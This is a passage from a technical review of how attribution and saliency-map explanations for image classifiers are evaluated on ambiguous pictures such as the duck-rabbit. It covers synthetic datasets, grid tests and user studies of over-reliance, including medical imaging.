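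A further test compared the scores with known answers on pictures of simple shapes against busy backgrounds, using ten explanation methods and four networks. ARCC agreed best with the known answers, and Average Drop agreed least. On a second artificial dataset, ARCC and ROAD did about equally well. Agreement with known answers is a better reason to trust a score than agreement with other scores, but the networks classified about 99% of the shapes correctly, so the test probably contained few close decisions.

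The formula may cause a problem with low-confidence pictures. If confidence in the chosen class never rises above 0.1 during masking, ROAD can't exceed 0.1, so ARCC can't exceed 0.25 even if the other two measures are perfect.

Xu-Darme and colleagues try to avoid unfamiliar pictures. They treat the map as a set of weights, use it to predict how the class score will respond to very small changes in the picture, and divide the error by the actual change in the score. Most of their test pictures differ from the original by no more than about one pixel turning from white to black. This could be a useful test of which small changes would tip a close decision if it were applied to the gap between the duck and rabbit scores instead of to one class score. But it favours the plain gradient, which by definition describes the effect of small changes. In the two-cue model, small changes leave the score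 unchanged, so a map of zeros would predict it perfectly, even though hiding both cues removes the label.

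## Experiments on images and models built for the purpose

Explanations are hard to score automatically because nobody knows in advance what evidence a network used. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by making the test pictures or the network themselves. Some make pictures that people can see in two ways. Others control which parts of a picture can affect the answer, so that they can tell when an explanation map is wrong. Few experiments combine ambiguous pictures with this kind of control.

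### One animal hidden in another

Ambivision, a dataset by Newen and colleagues, deals most directly with ambiguous objects. It has over 200 pictures of one animal hidden in the body of another, such as a penguin in a horse. Most are black and white, and 41 are in colour. The researchers made them with ChatGPT, using around 150 prompts for each usable picture. In one prompt, they asked for a fusion of a tiger and a falcon that would look like a crouching tiger from one angle and a swooping falcon from another.

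The annotations give each animal's name, a box around it, the position of its eye (the right eye if both are visible) and its gaze. Gaze is the direction in which the animal is looking, recorded as an arrow of length 1, or as (0, 0) if the animal faces straight ahead. Newen and colleagues kept only pictures in which eye position and gaze together distinguish the two animals, and put some of the others in a separate folder. The dataset therefore can't show how often gaze distinguishes the two readings of an ambiguous picture in general.

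Newen and colleagues then show explanations that seem to fail. Grad-CAM highlighted areas where the two animals merge. On a picture of a bear and a rabbit, the Integrated Gradients map for "bear" clearly marked the rabbit's head, and the maps for both labels marked the bear's face. They conclude from these results, and from the PIP-Net and ACE examples at the start of this report, that highlighting pixels or regions is not enough when two labels share them. They think explanations should use concepts such as gaze instead.

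The examples are not strong enough evidence for this conclusion. Newen and colleagues selected them by hand and give no score or count, so we don't know how often each method fails. They report neither how people voted on the pictures nor how close the class scores were. They also judge the maps by where the animals are. If the rabbit's head raised the network's score for "bear", the map was correct and the network was at fault. Similar maps for two labels can also be faithful, because the classes may share evidence. To show that the bear map was wrong, someone would have to mask the rabbit's head and find that the bear score stayed the same.

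Newen and colleagues make a stronger argument about what a map can express. A pixel map can show that the eye mattered, but it can't express a relation such as "the animal is looking left". Suppose a network labels a cartoon head "duck" when the pupil is on the left of the eye and "rabbit" when it is on the right. A faithful map would mark the eye in both cases. The picture would show where the pupil was, but the map wouldn't show that its position mattered rather than its size or darkness. In the duck-rabbit, even the pupil's position gives no clue, because both animals share the same eye.

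The same problem arises without any ambiguity. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) tested methods on datasets whose labels follow logical AND and OR rules, and none captured all the relevant information in every scenario. Our two-cue model shows why. Either the bill or the foot was enough for "duck", and each had a Shapley value of 1. Each would have the same value if the score of 2 required both, so you can't tell from these values which rule the classifier follows.

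### What the gaze arrows show

To test whether gaze helps classifiers, Newen and colleagues took ResNet and VGG networks trained on ImageNet and trained them further on Ambivision. They compared plain pictures with versions that had gaze arrows, marks at the eye or marks at random places. An answer counted as correct if it named either animal, although the results were the same when only one animal counted. Arrows and eye marks each raised accuracy by over 20%. Eye marks worked best, and they only had to be close to the eye.

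The random marks are a useful control because they show that not just any mark helps. But a mark at the eye also helps, and it carries no direction, which suggests that direction is not the main reason for the improvement. A simpler explanation is that both kinds of mark that helped do so by helping the network locate the animal's head. Marks on the beak or the ear would test this, as would arrows that start at the eye but point the wrong way.

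Newen and colleagues also supplied the eye position and gaze as numbers just before the final softmax step, and accuracy did not detectably improve. This fits the simpler explanation. They had deliberately varied eye positions and gazes within each class, so the numbers alone give little information about which animal is present. A position is useful mainly if it affects how the network processes that part of the picture, and that processing is finished by the last step.

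It is unclear whether the validation pictures also had arrows. If they did, the networks were tested with a cue that ordinary pictures don't contain. In one example, LIME highlighted the arrow when explaining the label "badger" for a picture of a badger and a pigeon. This suggests that the retrained network used the arrow, but it doesn't show that gaze had influenced the original network, which was trained on pictures without arrows.

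Takatsuki and colleagues provide better evidence about an unaltered model. As they rotated the duck-rabbit or moved a red circle across it, the balance between internal patches linked to "bird" and those linked to "rabbit" broadly followed the model's preference between the two answers. However, a patch inside such a model can also contain information from elsewhere in the picture, so the patches don't correspond exactly to the original pixels.

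They also generated 50 pictures meant to show a different animal after a quarter turn. For 37 to 44 of them, depending on the model, the preferred answer switched at a particular angle. Each picture came with matched pictures of the duck alone, the rabbit alone and the two side by side. Ambivision has no such matched set, which researchers could use to check whether a method that marks the wrong animal in a merged picture also does so when the animals are apart.

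### Grids of photographs

Ambivision's pictures look ambiguous, but we don't know what evidence the networks used. In grid tests, we know more about where the evidence is, but the pictures don't look ambiguous. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, placed four photographs in a two-by-two grid and made an attribution map for the class in one cell. In the basic version, the score is the share of positive attribution that falls in that cell, which is the same as the precision that Fresz and colleagues measured on their mosaics. A perfect map scores 1, and a uniform one scores 0.25.

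Rao and colleagues used only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence, hoping that each cell would then contain all the evidence for its own class. This can fail when classes look alike. In one grid with two species of dog, occlusion highlighted both dogs when explaining the label of one. The second dog's features did affect the first dog's score, so the map may have been correct even though it did worse on the test.

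Rao and colleagues' stricter version, DiFull, changes the network so that each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and each cell has its own final classifier. The other cells then can't affect that classifier's score, so any attribution to them is an error. To catch methods that highlight anything typical of the class, the researchers put a second photograph of the same class in the opposite corner.

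They tested eleven methods on VGG11 and ResNet18, with 2,000 maps per method in each version of the test. Methods that use the gradient at the input pixels did poorly on the basic grid because their positive values were spread over all four cells, but they were nearly perfect on DiFull. Grad-CAM did well on the basic grid when applied to the last layer, but on DiFull it marked both photographs of the repeated class. The other activation-based methods, except LayerCAM, also marked both. Occlusion did well on DiFull, while RISE did poorly on both versions.

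Passing DiFull is weak evidence that a gradient method's explanations are correct. The gradient for a disconnected pixel is always zero, so the method can't fail, however poor its map is within the correct cell. Guided backpropagation passed, although it had failed the weight randomisation test. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't be used to evaluate attributions inside the correct cell.

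They also found that methods disagree partly because some explain more of the network than others. Grad-CAM usually explains only the last part, whereas Integrated Gradients explains the whole network. When applied to the last layer, the two methods located the correct cell about equally well. Blurring the Integrated Gradients maps made at the input also brought the methods closer. On VGG11, the rank correlation between their scores on individual grids rose from 0.34 to 0.80. The four-step check for disagreements would be better if it also required methods to explain the same layers.

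A grid is ambiguous in that it shows several objects, but each label has its own cell. We can't divide the duck-rabbit into a duck cell and a rabbit cell. The grid closest to our problem shows two similar dogs, and the basic test couldn't distinguish a faithful map from a faulty one on it. DiFull can, but only because it prevents either dog from affecting the other's score.

### A network that ignores the bottom of the picture

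In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024), Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau built a network whose class scores can't depend on the bottom 54 of a picture's 224 rows, or 24% of its area. They took a network similar to VGG16 and permanently set to zero the connections from the lower part of its last feature maps. The network still chose the official ImageNet label for 66.5% of validation photographs, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the restriction.

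The test pictures each show two objects of the same kind, one above and one in the unseen strip. One set consists of stacked ImageNet photographs, and the other comes from an image generator. The researchers measured how much of each map lies in the unseen strip:

$$\mu(\Lambda) = \frac{\lVert \Lambda_{\text{unseen}} \rVert_2}{\lVert \Lambda \rVert_2}$$

$\Lambda$ is the map, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of its squared values. The correct result is 0. The table gives the averages multiplied by 100.

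| Method | Stacked photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

These numbers are not percentages of the attribution. A map with the same value everywhere would score about 49, since the square root of 0.24 is 0.49, so Eigen-CAM did no better than a uniform map. For a map that scores 22.7, the unseen strip contains about 5% of the total squared values, which is a modest error.

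Most of these methods go wrong because they give each feature map a single weight. Suppose a feature map detects bills and has the value 1 in two places, one that the rest of the network uses and one in the unseen strip. The class score is twice the first value and doesn't depend on the second, so the gradients are 2 and 0. Grad-CAM averages them to get a weight of 1 and gives both places a value of 1. HiResCAM multiplies the value at each place by its own gradient, which gives the correct values of 2 and 0. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that, in a simple network with random starting weights and more than 20 feature maps, Grad-CAM is expected to highlight any active area, even if the network doesn't use it.

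This averaging error matters for Ambivision, which used both VGG and ResNet networks. In a VGG network, the error may cause Grad-CAM to mark the wrong animal. A ResNet averages each of its last feature maps before computing the class scores, so the gradient is the same at every place in a map and this error can't occur. If Grad-CAM marks the rabbit in a ResNet's last layer when explaining "bear", there is more reason to suspect that the network used the rabbit.

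We could also use the restricted network to test explanations of ambiguous pictures. If we put a duck in the visible part and a rabbit in the unseen strip, people could defend either label, but the network could use only the duck. Taimeskhanov and colleagues put the same kind of object in both places, so the label was never in doubt. The duck and rabbit test would work only if the animals were in separate places, not if they were merged.

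### Birds with removable parts

Researchers can also draw pictures in which they control every part, but that control doesn't tell them what a network learned. If a bird's beak and tail both identify its species, a network may use either one. *XAI-Units* (2025) warns that correct answers derived from artificial data may not match how an imperfect trained model works. Domeniconi and colleagues had to assume that their networks used the geometric shapes in the pictures rather than the busy backgrounds.

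In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) remove parts of cartoon birds and measure the effect on the network. Each bird has five removable parts (beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail), and each part comes in several versions. These allow 2,592 combinations, 50 of which serve as species. The dataset has 50,000 training pictures and 500 test pictures. The researchers also removed random parts from half of the training pictures, so a bird without a beak resembles pictures the network was trained on, whereas a masked photograph might not. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) credits this approach with keeping the reference answer close to the model's decision process.

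Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. One score compares how much attribution each part receives with how far the class score falls when only that part is missing. Another measures whether the attribution map changes correctly with the class being explained. Suppose the bird in the picture shares only its beak and feet with species A, and only its wings and tail with species B. The map for A should give more attribution to the beak and feet than the map for B does, and less to the wings and tail. For both scores, 1 is perfect, and we would expect random maps to score 0.5.

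| Method | Part importance: VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT | Change with class: VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Gradient times input | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

Integrated Gradients nearly always found the right parts for each class, so a pixel map can distinguish two labels for one picture when the labels depend on different parts. Grad-CAM did no better than chance on ViT, a transformer network. This test is more demanding than Williamson and colleagues' overlap test, which two random maps would pass. The prototype network ProtoPNet scored only 0.24 for part importance and 0.46 for change with class.

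The low scores for part importance are harder to interpret. If the 50 species are a random sample of the combinations, tail, wings and beak alone would identify a bird about 80% of the time. Many parts are therefore redundant, as in our two-cue model, where hiding one cue had no effect although the Shapley values were 1 and 1. A method that gives credit to redundant parts can score low even when it correctly measures what it was designed to measure. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the score assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately.

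Hesse and colleagues also tested a contrastive method, which swaps pieces of one picture's feature maps with pieces from a picture of a rival class, selecting the swaps that do most to change the label. When two birds differed in only one part and faced the same way, the method made an average of 1.65 swaps between places that had no bird part in common. In another pair, it swapped an area around one bird's eye with the other's neck. Hesse and colleagues call such swaps meaningless, and they would confuse a user. But because the method selects swaps for their effect on the network, they may faithfully show that the network responds to strange combinations.

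The birds with missing parts are closer to ambiguous objects than the complete birds are. If two species differ only in their beaks, a bird with no beak could belong to either. Hesse and colleagues trained their networks to give equal probability to every species that fits the remaining parts, so the networks should give these two species nearly equal probabilities. The right answer to "Why species A rather than B?" would be that no visible part favours either. Their tests of explanations started from pictures of complete birds, but they could repeat the tests starting from incomplete ones.

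This would cover missing evidence but not conflicting evidence, such as a bird with one species' beak and another's tail. No such hybrid appears in the training pictures, so networks might treat it as unfamiliar. Other artificial datasets rule out both missing and conflicting evidence. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) assembles pictures from 16 abstract patterns and defines three classes by six rules. A check of every possible combination confirmed that none satisfies two rules at once, so every picture that fits a rule has exactly one correct explanation.

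Results from artificial pictures may also not carry over to real ones, as *FunnyNodules* (2025) warns about its own dataset of simplified lung nodules with adjustable features. A method that fails on simple pictures is unlikely to be reliable on harder ones, but success on simple pictures is weaker evidence of how it will perform on harder ones.

### Concepts inside a model

Newen and colleagues want explanations in terms of concepts, and Agate tried this on classic ambiguous pictures. Agate trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal activity using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Using plain pictures of ducks and rabbits, Agate then picked 15 features that indicated a duck rather than a rabbit and 15 that indicated the reverse, and did the same for other pairs.

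A concept found this way is more useful as an explanation if changing it changes the answer. By strengthening the rabbit features, Agate changed the description to "rabbit" for only four of 12 duck-rabbit pictures. For pictures with hidden faces, strengthening the features for one reading raised its share of the descriptions from 30% to 60%, but strengthening those for the other reading left its share at 50%. For the young or old woman, strengthening features changed only details such as hair and hats. Agate did not compare these results with strengthening random features, so we can't tell how much of the effect is specific to the chosen ones.

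Agate's method still has an advantage over Ambivision's arrows because it intervenes in the model without retraining it. A similar test could settle whether gaze affects a classifier's output. Researchers would look for internal features that distinguish animals facing left from animals facing right, alter those features while the network processes a merged picture, and check whether the gap between the two class scores changes.

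### Explanations in words

Unlike a heatmap, a sentence can state a relation, such as "the bill points left". Multimodal models produce such sentences easily, but asking for them can affect the answer. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) gave four models two to four classes, with one or five labelled examples of each, and asked them to classify a new picture. The models gave either the label alone or the label with one of four kinds of explanation. The simplest was a short text, and the most demanding used description logic, a formal language for defining categories.

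Accuracy fell from 93.8% when the models gave no explanation to 90.1% when they explained in description logic, a strict formal language. When they explained in ordinary words, it was about 93.6%. Most of the drop with description logic came from one model, Qwen3 VL 8B, which fell from 95.1% to 83.0%. Accuracy across the other three fell by less than one percentage point. The formal language was a problem mainly for Qwen3 VL 8B, so the paper's title somewhat overstates the results.

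Another model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, graded the explanations from 1 to 5 on nine qualities. One quality was whether the explanation named features that separate the chosen class from the alternatives. Higher grades on this quality tended to accompany correct answers, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.35. The grade fell from 3.86 with two classes to 3.40 with four. Part of the correlation may arise because an explanation for a wrong answer can hardly name real features that favour the wrong class.

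The grades also don't measure faithfulness. The grader saw the picture and the explanation, but nobody changed the features mentioned in the explanation to see whether the label depended on them. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues note that a model can identify a flower correctly while giving the wrong number of petals. They used ordinary pictures of animals, flowers, textures and everyday objects, none chosen for ambiguity. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images* (2024) tested twelve models on ambiguous pictures and found that rewording the question significantly influenced which interpretation they reported.

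*When to Call an Apple Red* (Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to combining ambiguity with a known answer. The researchers took black-and-white outline drawings and coloured in a measured share of each object, from 0% to 100%. An apple that is 40% red and 60% white can reasonably count as either colour. They asked five models what colour each object was, and what share of it must have a colour for that colour to be the right answer. If a model's answer to the second question is 50%, it should call the 40% red apple white.

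GPT-5-mini's answers contradicted its stated rule in nearly 60% of cases when the object had a typical colour. In one example it gave a threshold of 50% and described the apple as mostly white, but still answered "red". Four of the five models named the typical colour in 15–25% of cases where the object had no colour. They did not do this for plain shapes, which have no typical colour. The stated rules also changed with the picture. Qwen3.5-9B gave an average threshold of about 30% for uncoloured objects and over 60% for fully coloured ones. It apparently generated a new rule for each picture, so the rule would be a poor guide to its next decision. Newer models may be more consistent.

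The 173 human participants didn't follow their stated rules exactly either. Those who stated a threshold before seeing the pictures gave an average of 60%, but switched to the colour name at about 33%. For those who stated it afterwards, the figures were 52% and 26%. Nemitz and colleagues still describe people as faithful to their rules, because people are known to overestimate how much of an object is coloured, whereas the models estimated it accurately. That is a reasonable defence of the participants' sincerity, but their stated thresholds would still give the wrong prediction for an apple that was 45% red.

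This test works because the share of coloured pixels is easy to measure, but a duck-rabbit has no such percentage. The nearest equivalent is the mixing value in Hu and colleagues' generated pictures, though it measures the text given to the generator, not how much of the finished animal is a duck.

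## Studies of people using the explanations

An explanation can match what a model computed without people learning anything from it. Researchers therefore show explanations to people and give them a task to test whether they learn from them. Different tasks apply different standards of correctness, so two user studies can rank the same methods differently without contradicting each other.

### Four tasks

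The easiest task to give participants is rating the explanations. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students scored saliency maps from 1 to 5 on whether the maps gave enough information to understand the model's decision. A high score means the map seemed to the students to explain the decision, which is a form of plausibility.

Another task is to predict what the model will do. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues asked 64 people whether a network would detect the cat or horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, they could study 12 similar pictures and the network's results on them. People who also saw attribution maps for those pictures were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people who did not. This is the closest of the four tasks to a test of faithfulness,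 because a map that misrepresents the model should lead to wrong predictions. In similar experiments in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting what the classifier would do.

In a third kind of study, people decide whether the model's label is right. This measures how much an explanation helps them decide, and it requires a label that everyone accepts. In a fourth kind, people try to classify a picture from the highlighted part alone. This tests whether that part is enough for a person, as a sufficient set is enough for a classifier.

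Three of these tasks would work for the duck-rabbit. People could rate a map of it, predict whether covering the bill would change the label, or try to name the animal from a fragment. But researchers could not score answers to "Is 'duck' the right label?" as right or wrong.

### Easy, medium and hard photographs

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, ran the main early study of easy and hard cases. They showed 320 people a photograph with ResNet-34's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some people saw nothing else. Others also saw one of four aids:

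- a Grad-CAM map
- a map from Extremal Perturbation (EP), which searches for a set of pixels of a given size that maximises the confidence
- a map from a program that marks the most prominent object without consulting the classifier
- the three "nearest neighbours", which are the training photographs of the predicted class that the network represents most similarly

The researchers sorted the photographs into easy, medium and hard by the network's confidence and whether its label was right. Easy photographs were labelled correctly with at least 80% confidence or wrongly with less than 30%. Hard ones were labelled correctly with less than 30% confidence or wrongly with at least 80%. Medium ones had a confidence between 40% and 60%. Half of each set had a wrong label, so guessing would give 50% correct answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for ImageNet photographs and for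 a subset of 120 dog breeds.

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet easy | ImageNet medium | ImageNet hard | Dogs easy | Dogs medium | Dogs hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 85.4 | 73.6 | 59.6 | 77.0 | 52.4 | 45.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 87.5 | 75.2 | 58.7 | 76.7 | 58.1 | 39.9 |
| EP | 91.8 | 71.0 | 57.6 | 72.6 | 51.7 | 43.5 |
| Prominent object | 89.3 | 72.1 | 55.5 | 77.1 | 56.2 | 43.7 |
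| Nearest neighbours | 92.7 | 71.1 | 65.0 | 78.4 | 50.0 | 39.6 |

Each figure comes from roughly 200 answers, so gaps of five or six points in the medium and hard columns could be due to chance. The overall results are more reliable. They also include adversarial examples, which the network got wrong. On ImageNet, people with nearest neighbours were right 76.1% of the time, and the other groups 72–74%. On dogs, people with no explanation scored 61.7%. Those with EP scored 56.7% and those with nearest neighbours 57.2%, both significantly lower. The 60.6% scored with Grad-CAM was not significantly lower, so the finding that attribution maps hurt performance on dogs depends mainly on EP.

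The explanations mostly made people more willing to agree with the network. On unaltered dog photographs, people with no explanation accepted 75% of the right labels and 58% of the wrong ones. With EP they accepted 79% and 68%, and with nearest neighbours 80% and 67%. The increase in wrong labels accepted is over-reliance. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a heatmap often covers much of the dog without picking out the feature that identifies the breed. The neighbours often show a breed almost identical to the right one.

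People shown nearest neighbours were still the most accurate on dogs when the researchers weighted the sets by how common such photographs are. They would then be right 82.9% of the time, compared with 81.1% for the network alone with a rule that rejects labels below 50% confidence. People given only the confidence or a heatmap did worse than the network alone. But the network labels about 71% of the weighted photographs correctly with high confidence, and people with nearest neighbours accepted 97% of those labels. Their readiness to agree improves their accuracy on the usual mix of photographs, although it makes them less accurate on the doubtful ones.

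The prominent-object map did about as well as Grad-CAM in both overall comparisons, although it contains no information about the classifier. This task therefore can't distinguish a faithful map from one unrelated to the classifier. Nearest neighbours may help by showing people what the class looks like, which has little to do with the network's decision. For example, when the network wrongly called a bird a lorikeet, the neighbours all had a blue and orange pattern that the bird lacked.

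The medium photographs come closest to ambiguous images, but Nguyen and colleagues did not select them for ambiguity. A confidence of 50% could mean that a second class has 45%, or that hundreds of classes share the rest. The researchers found debatable official labels on about 63% of the medium photographs that people with nearest neighbours had judged wrongly, so many of these errors may have been defensible answers. Some of the hard photographs could also reasonably belong to several categories.

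Automatic scores hardly predicted which maps helped people. The researchers tested three scores for how well a map overlaps a hand-drawn box, including the pointing game. The scores' correlations with people's accuracy were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 in all other cases. All three scores measure plausibility, so deletion or insertion might predict people's accuracy better.

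### Showing several sufficient regions

Shitole and colleagues tested their structured attention graphs with a prediction task. Sixty engineering students each compared two copies of ten photographs, with different patches hidden in each copy, and predicted which copy the network would assign the original label with more confidence. They answered once without help and again with a graph, a Grad-CAM map or a map from I-GOS, a method that searches for the mask that most lowers the network's confidence.

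People answered an average of 8.6 of the ten questions correctly with the graph, 5.3 with Grad-CAM and 5.4 with I-GOS. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a later review by the same group, describes the graph's result as a rise from 57% to 86%. The two heatmaps lowered accuracy slightly, perhaps because they drew attention to a single region. People who used the graph were less confident when they were wrong than when they were right, while people who used heatmaps were about equally confident in both cases.

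In a follow-up with 40 more people, one group saw only the regions at the top of the graph, without the confidence after each deletion. They did significantly worse than people with the full graph, so showing several sufficient regions was not enough to produce this result. Another group had the graph but couldn't click to highlight the parts relevant to a question, and their accuracy was 66%. People took about 70% longer to use the graph than a heatmap.

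The task favours the graph because the question is about confidence after hiding patches, which the graph displays. People still had to work out the answer for new combinations of patches, but a heatmap gave them much less relevant information. The result is good evidence that a single heatmap leaves out information about how a network behaves, but not that the graph would help anyone decide what an ambiguous picture shows.

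### Recognising a picture from a fragment

Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, hid all but 5% of each picture. Either people or an explanation method chose the visible part. To get the human choices, the researchers recorded where people looked while classifying the picture or asked them to draw around the relevant area. The explanation methods were Grad-CAM and XRAI, which scores connected regions.

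In the stricter of two classification experiments, 24 new participants saw a label and then a fragment, and judged whether they matched. A wrong label always named a similar category, such as "windmill" for a lighthouse. The researchers also gave the fragments to the network that the methods were explaining and checked whether the right class was among its top five predictions.

| Who or what chose the part | People's errors: objects | People's errors: indoor scenes | People's errors: landscapes | Network's top-five successes: objects |
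|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's gaze | 4.0% | 6.2% | 12.9% | 35% |
| People's drawing | 4.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% | 80% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% | 30% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 16.2% | 19.4% | 50% |

Neither explanation method was better for people overall. Masking can make a clear photograph ambiguous. Grad-CAM often marked the base of a lighthouse or windmill, which does little to distinguish the two. In photographs of offices, XRAI tended to pick out a computer screen, a dark square that is hard to identify without its surroundings.

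More surprisingly, the last column shows that the network recognised objects more often from the parts people drew than from the parts that were supposed to explain its own decisions. The test used only 20 object pictures and filled the hidden areas with black, and neither method was designed to find a sufficient set covering 5% of a picture. Still, people may do badly with a fragment because it doesn't contain enough information for the network either, so their errors need not come from a difference between human and machine vision.

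### Ratings of maps for wrong labels

People can compare two maps for a misclassified picture, one for the predicted class and one for the official class, much as they can for the duck-rabbit. In *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods*, Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues (2021) showed people both maps for misclassified animals and asked whether the maps justified the mistake. The average ratings for nine methods ran from 3.11 to 3.38 on a five-point scale, where 3 means "neither agree nor disagree". Individual ratings typically varied by more than a point, so these averages barely separate the methods.

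In a second experiment, people saw maps for the network's four highest-ranked classes and had to pick the map for the true class. They were right 43.9% of the time with Grad-CAM but only 23.7% with FullGrad, a method that combines gradients from several layers. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Yet FullGrad had the second-highest rating for justifying mistakes and the highest, 4.51 out of 5, for consistently marking the same parts of a bird. People can evidently approve of maps that don't help them identify the class being explained. A method that always outlined the animal would also rate well on consistency, even though its maps wouldn't distinguish one class from another.

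### Three methods compared by people and by scores

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, used ratings, a prediction task and automatic scores to evaluate Grad-CAM, LIME and guided backpropagation. Each of the 166 participants, mostly graduates in information technology, worked with one of the three methods. They saw three photographs of a class with the saliency maps for those photographs, estimated how often ResNet50 classified that class correctly, and predicted its success on six more photographs.

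Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups. Grad-CAM users' estimates of the network's accuracy were off by 18.1 percentage points on average, compared with 20.3 for guided backpropagation and 21.3 for LIME. Grad-CAM users mispredicted 37% of the new photographs, compared with 39% for guided backpropagation users and 40% for LIME users, though only the difference from LIME was significant. These advantages are small, and without a group that saw no maps, we can't tell whether any of the three methods helped.

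Guided backpropagation did best on four of the seven automatic scores, including deletion, although it had failed the weight randomisation test. Several scores were also better where people were less accurate. Under LIME, for example, people's estimates were worse for classes whose maps had better insertion scores. The experiment covered only 12 classes, so such patterns may reflect which classes were hard to judge rather than the maps themselves.

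### When the right label is in doubt

Most of these studies tested hard pictures or ordinary ones, not ambiguous ones. A photograph of an obscure dog breed is hard because most people don't know the breed, but it still has a correct label. Samuel and colleagues chose pictures that the network got wrong, and Müller and colleagues made clear pictures hard by hiding most of each one. Alqaraawi and colleagues used photographs that could contain several objects, but their network could label each object separately instead of having to choose one.

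*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) used images that are ambiguous in this report's sense. It chose 50 photographs that each showed at least two kinds of object, and showed 200 people maps without saying which object each map was for. Participants considered the possible targets before they learned the right one. This design can test whether a map distinguishes two defensible labels. But the objects in such photographs usually occupy separate areas, so success wouldn't mean that the method could separate the duck from the rabbit in the duck-rabbit drawing.

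Two studies suggest that explanations might reduce over-reliance on a model in some tasks. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested networks that first detect named features and then compute the label from them. In one study, 342 people in four groups sorted photographs of two look-alike sparrow species. One group had no help, another saw only the model's label, and two saw the label and which of six features, such as a striped chest, the model had detected. One of these last two groups could also correct a feature and watch the label change. In the other study, people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent. When the model was wrong, people who saw its detected features were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its label.

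Bogani and colleagues conclude that these explanations help when a task seems difficult, the features are easy to identify and people actively use the controls. One likely reason is that people can check a named feature against the image. If the explanation lists a striped chest and the bird has a plain one, they have grounds to reject the label. A heatmap over the chest gives them no such claim to check. Both sparrows still have a correct name, so this is evidence about difficult images rather than ambiguous objects.

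Over-reliance is more harmful in medicine. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, who preferred a box around the finding combined with a written report. Across all the kinds of explanation tested, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses. The explanations evidently did not prevent this trust, though the figure doesn't show that they caused it.

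Attribution maps also seem to be poor at flagging errors. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) tested this with a program instead of human readers. The program measured how strongly each map concentrated on the relevant part of the chest and combined this with the model's confidence to detect mistakes. Adding the map never improved the detector's area under the curve (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) by more than 0.011. For one of the two networks, the relation between a well-placed map and a correct answer reversed from one hospital to another.

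The labels in that study came from a consensus of radiologists, so any disagreement had been settled before the test began. No study of explanations for medical images seems to have selected cases because experts disagreed about them. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) partly avoided the problem by asking 85 clinical participants to judge one finding per radiograph and telling them that it was not necessarily the only or most important one.

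If experts disagree, researchers can't measure over-reliance by counting wrong answers. Suppose six of ten radiologists call a spot malignant, and nine do after seeing a map for "malignant". The map has changed three opinions, but we can't say whether it improved them. Researchers could show a second group the map for "benign" on the same scan. If each group moved towards the label on its map, the radiologists would be following the maps regardless of what the scan showed.

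### Explaining doubt and showing both sides

Doctors may need a different kind of explanation when a case is ambiguous. Participants in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), which apparently did not use images, objected to getting the same types of argument for every case and expected them to vary with complexity or ambiguity. When participants wrote their own explanations, they often ruled out other diagnoses, yet experts gave low ratings to generated explanations that did this. People's ratings therefore don't reliably predict even the kind of explanation they would give themselves.

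A system can also say where its doubt comes from. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, train a network to reconstruct its input from its own internal summary. They then calculate uncertainty as

$$\sigma(x) = \sum_j \omega_j\,|x_j - \hat{x}_j|$$

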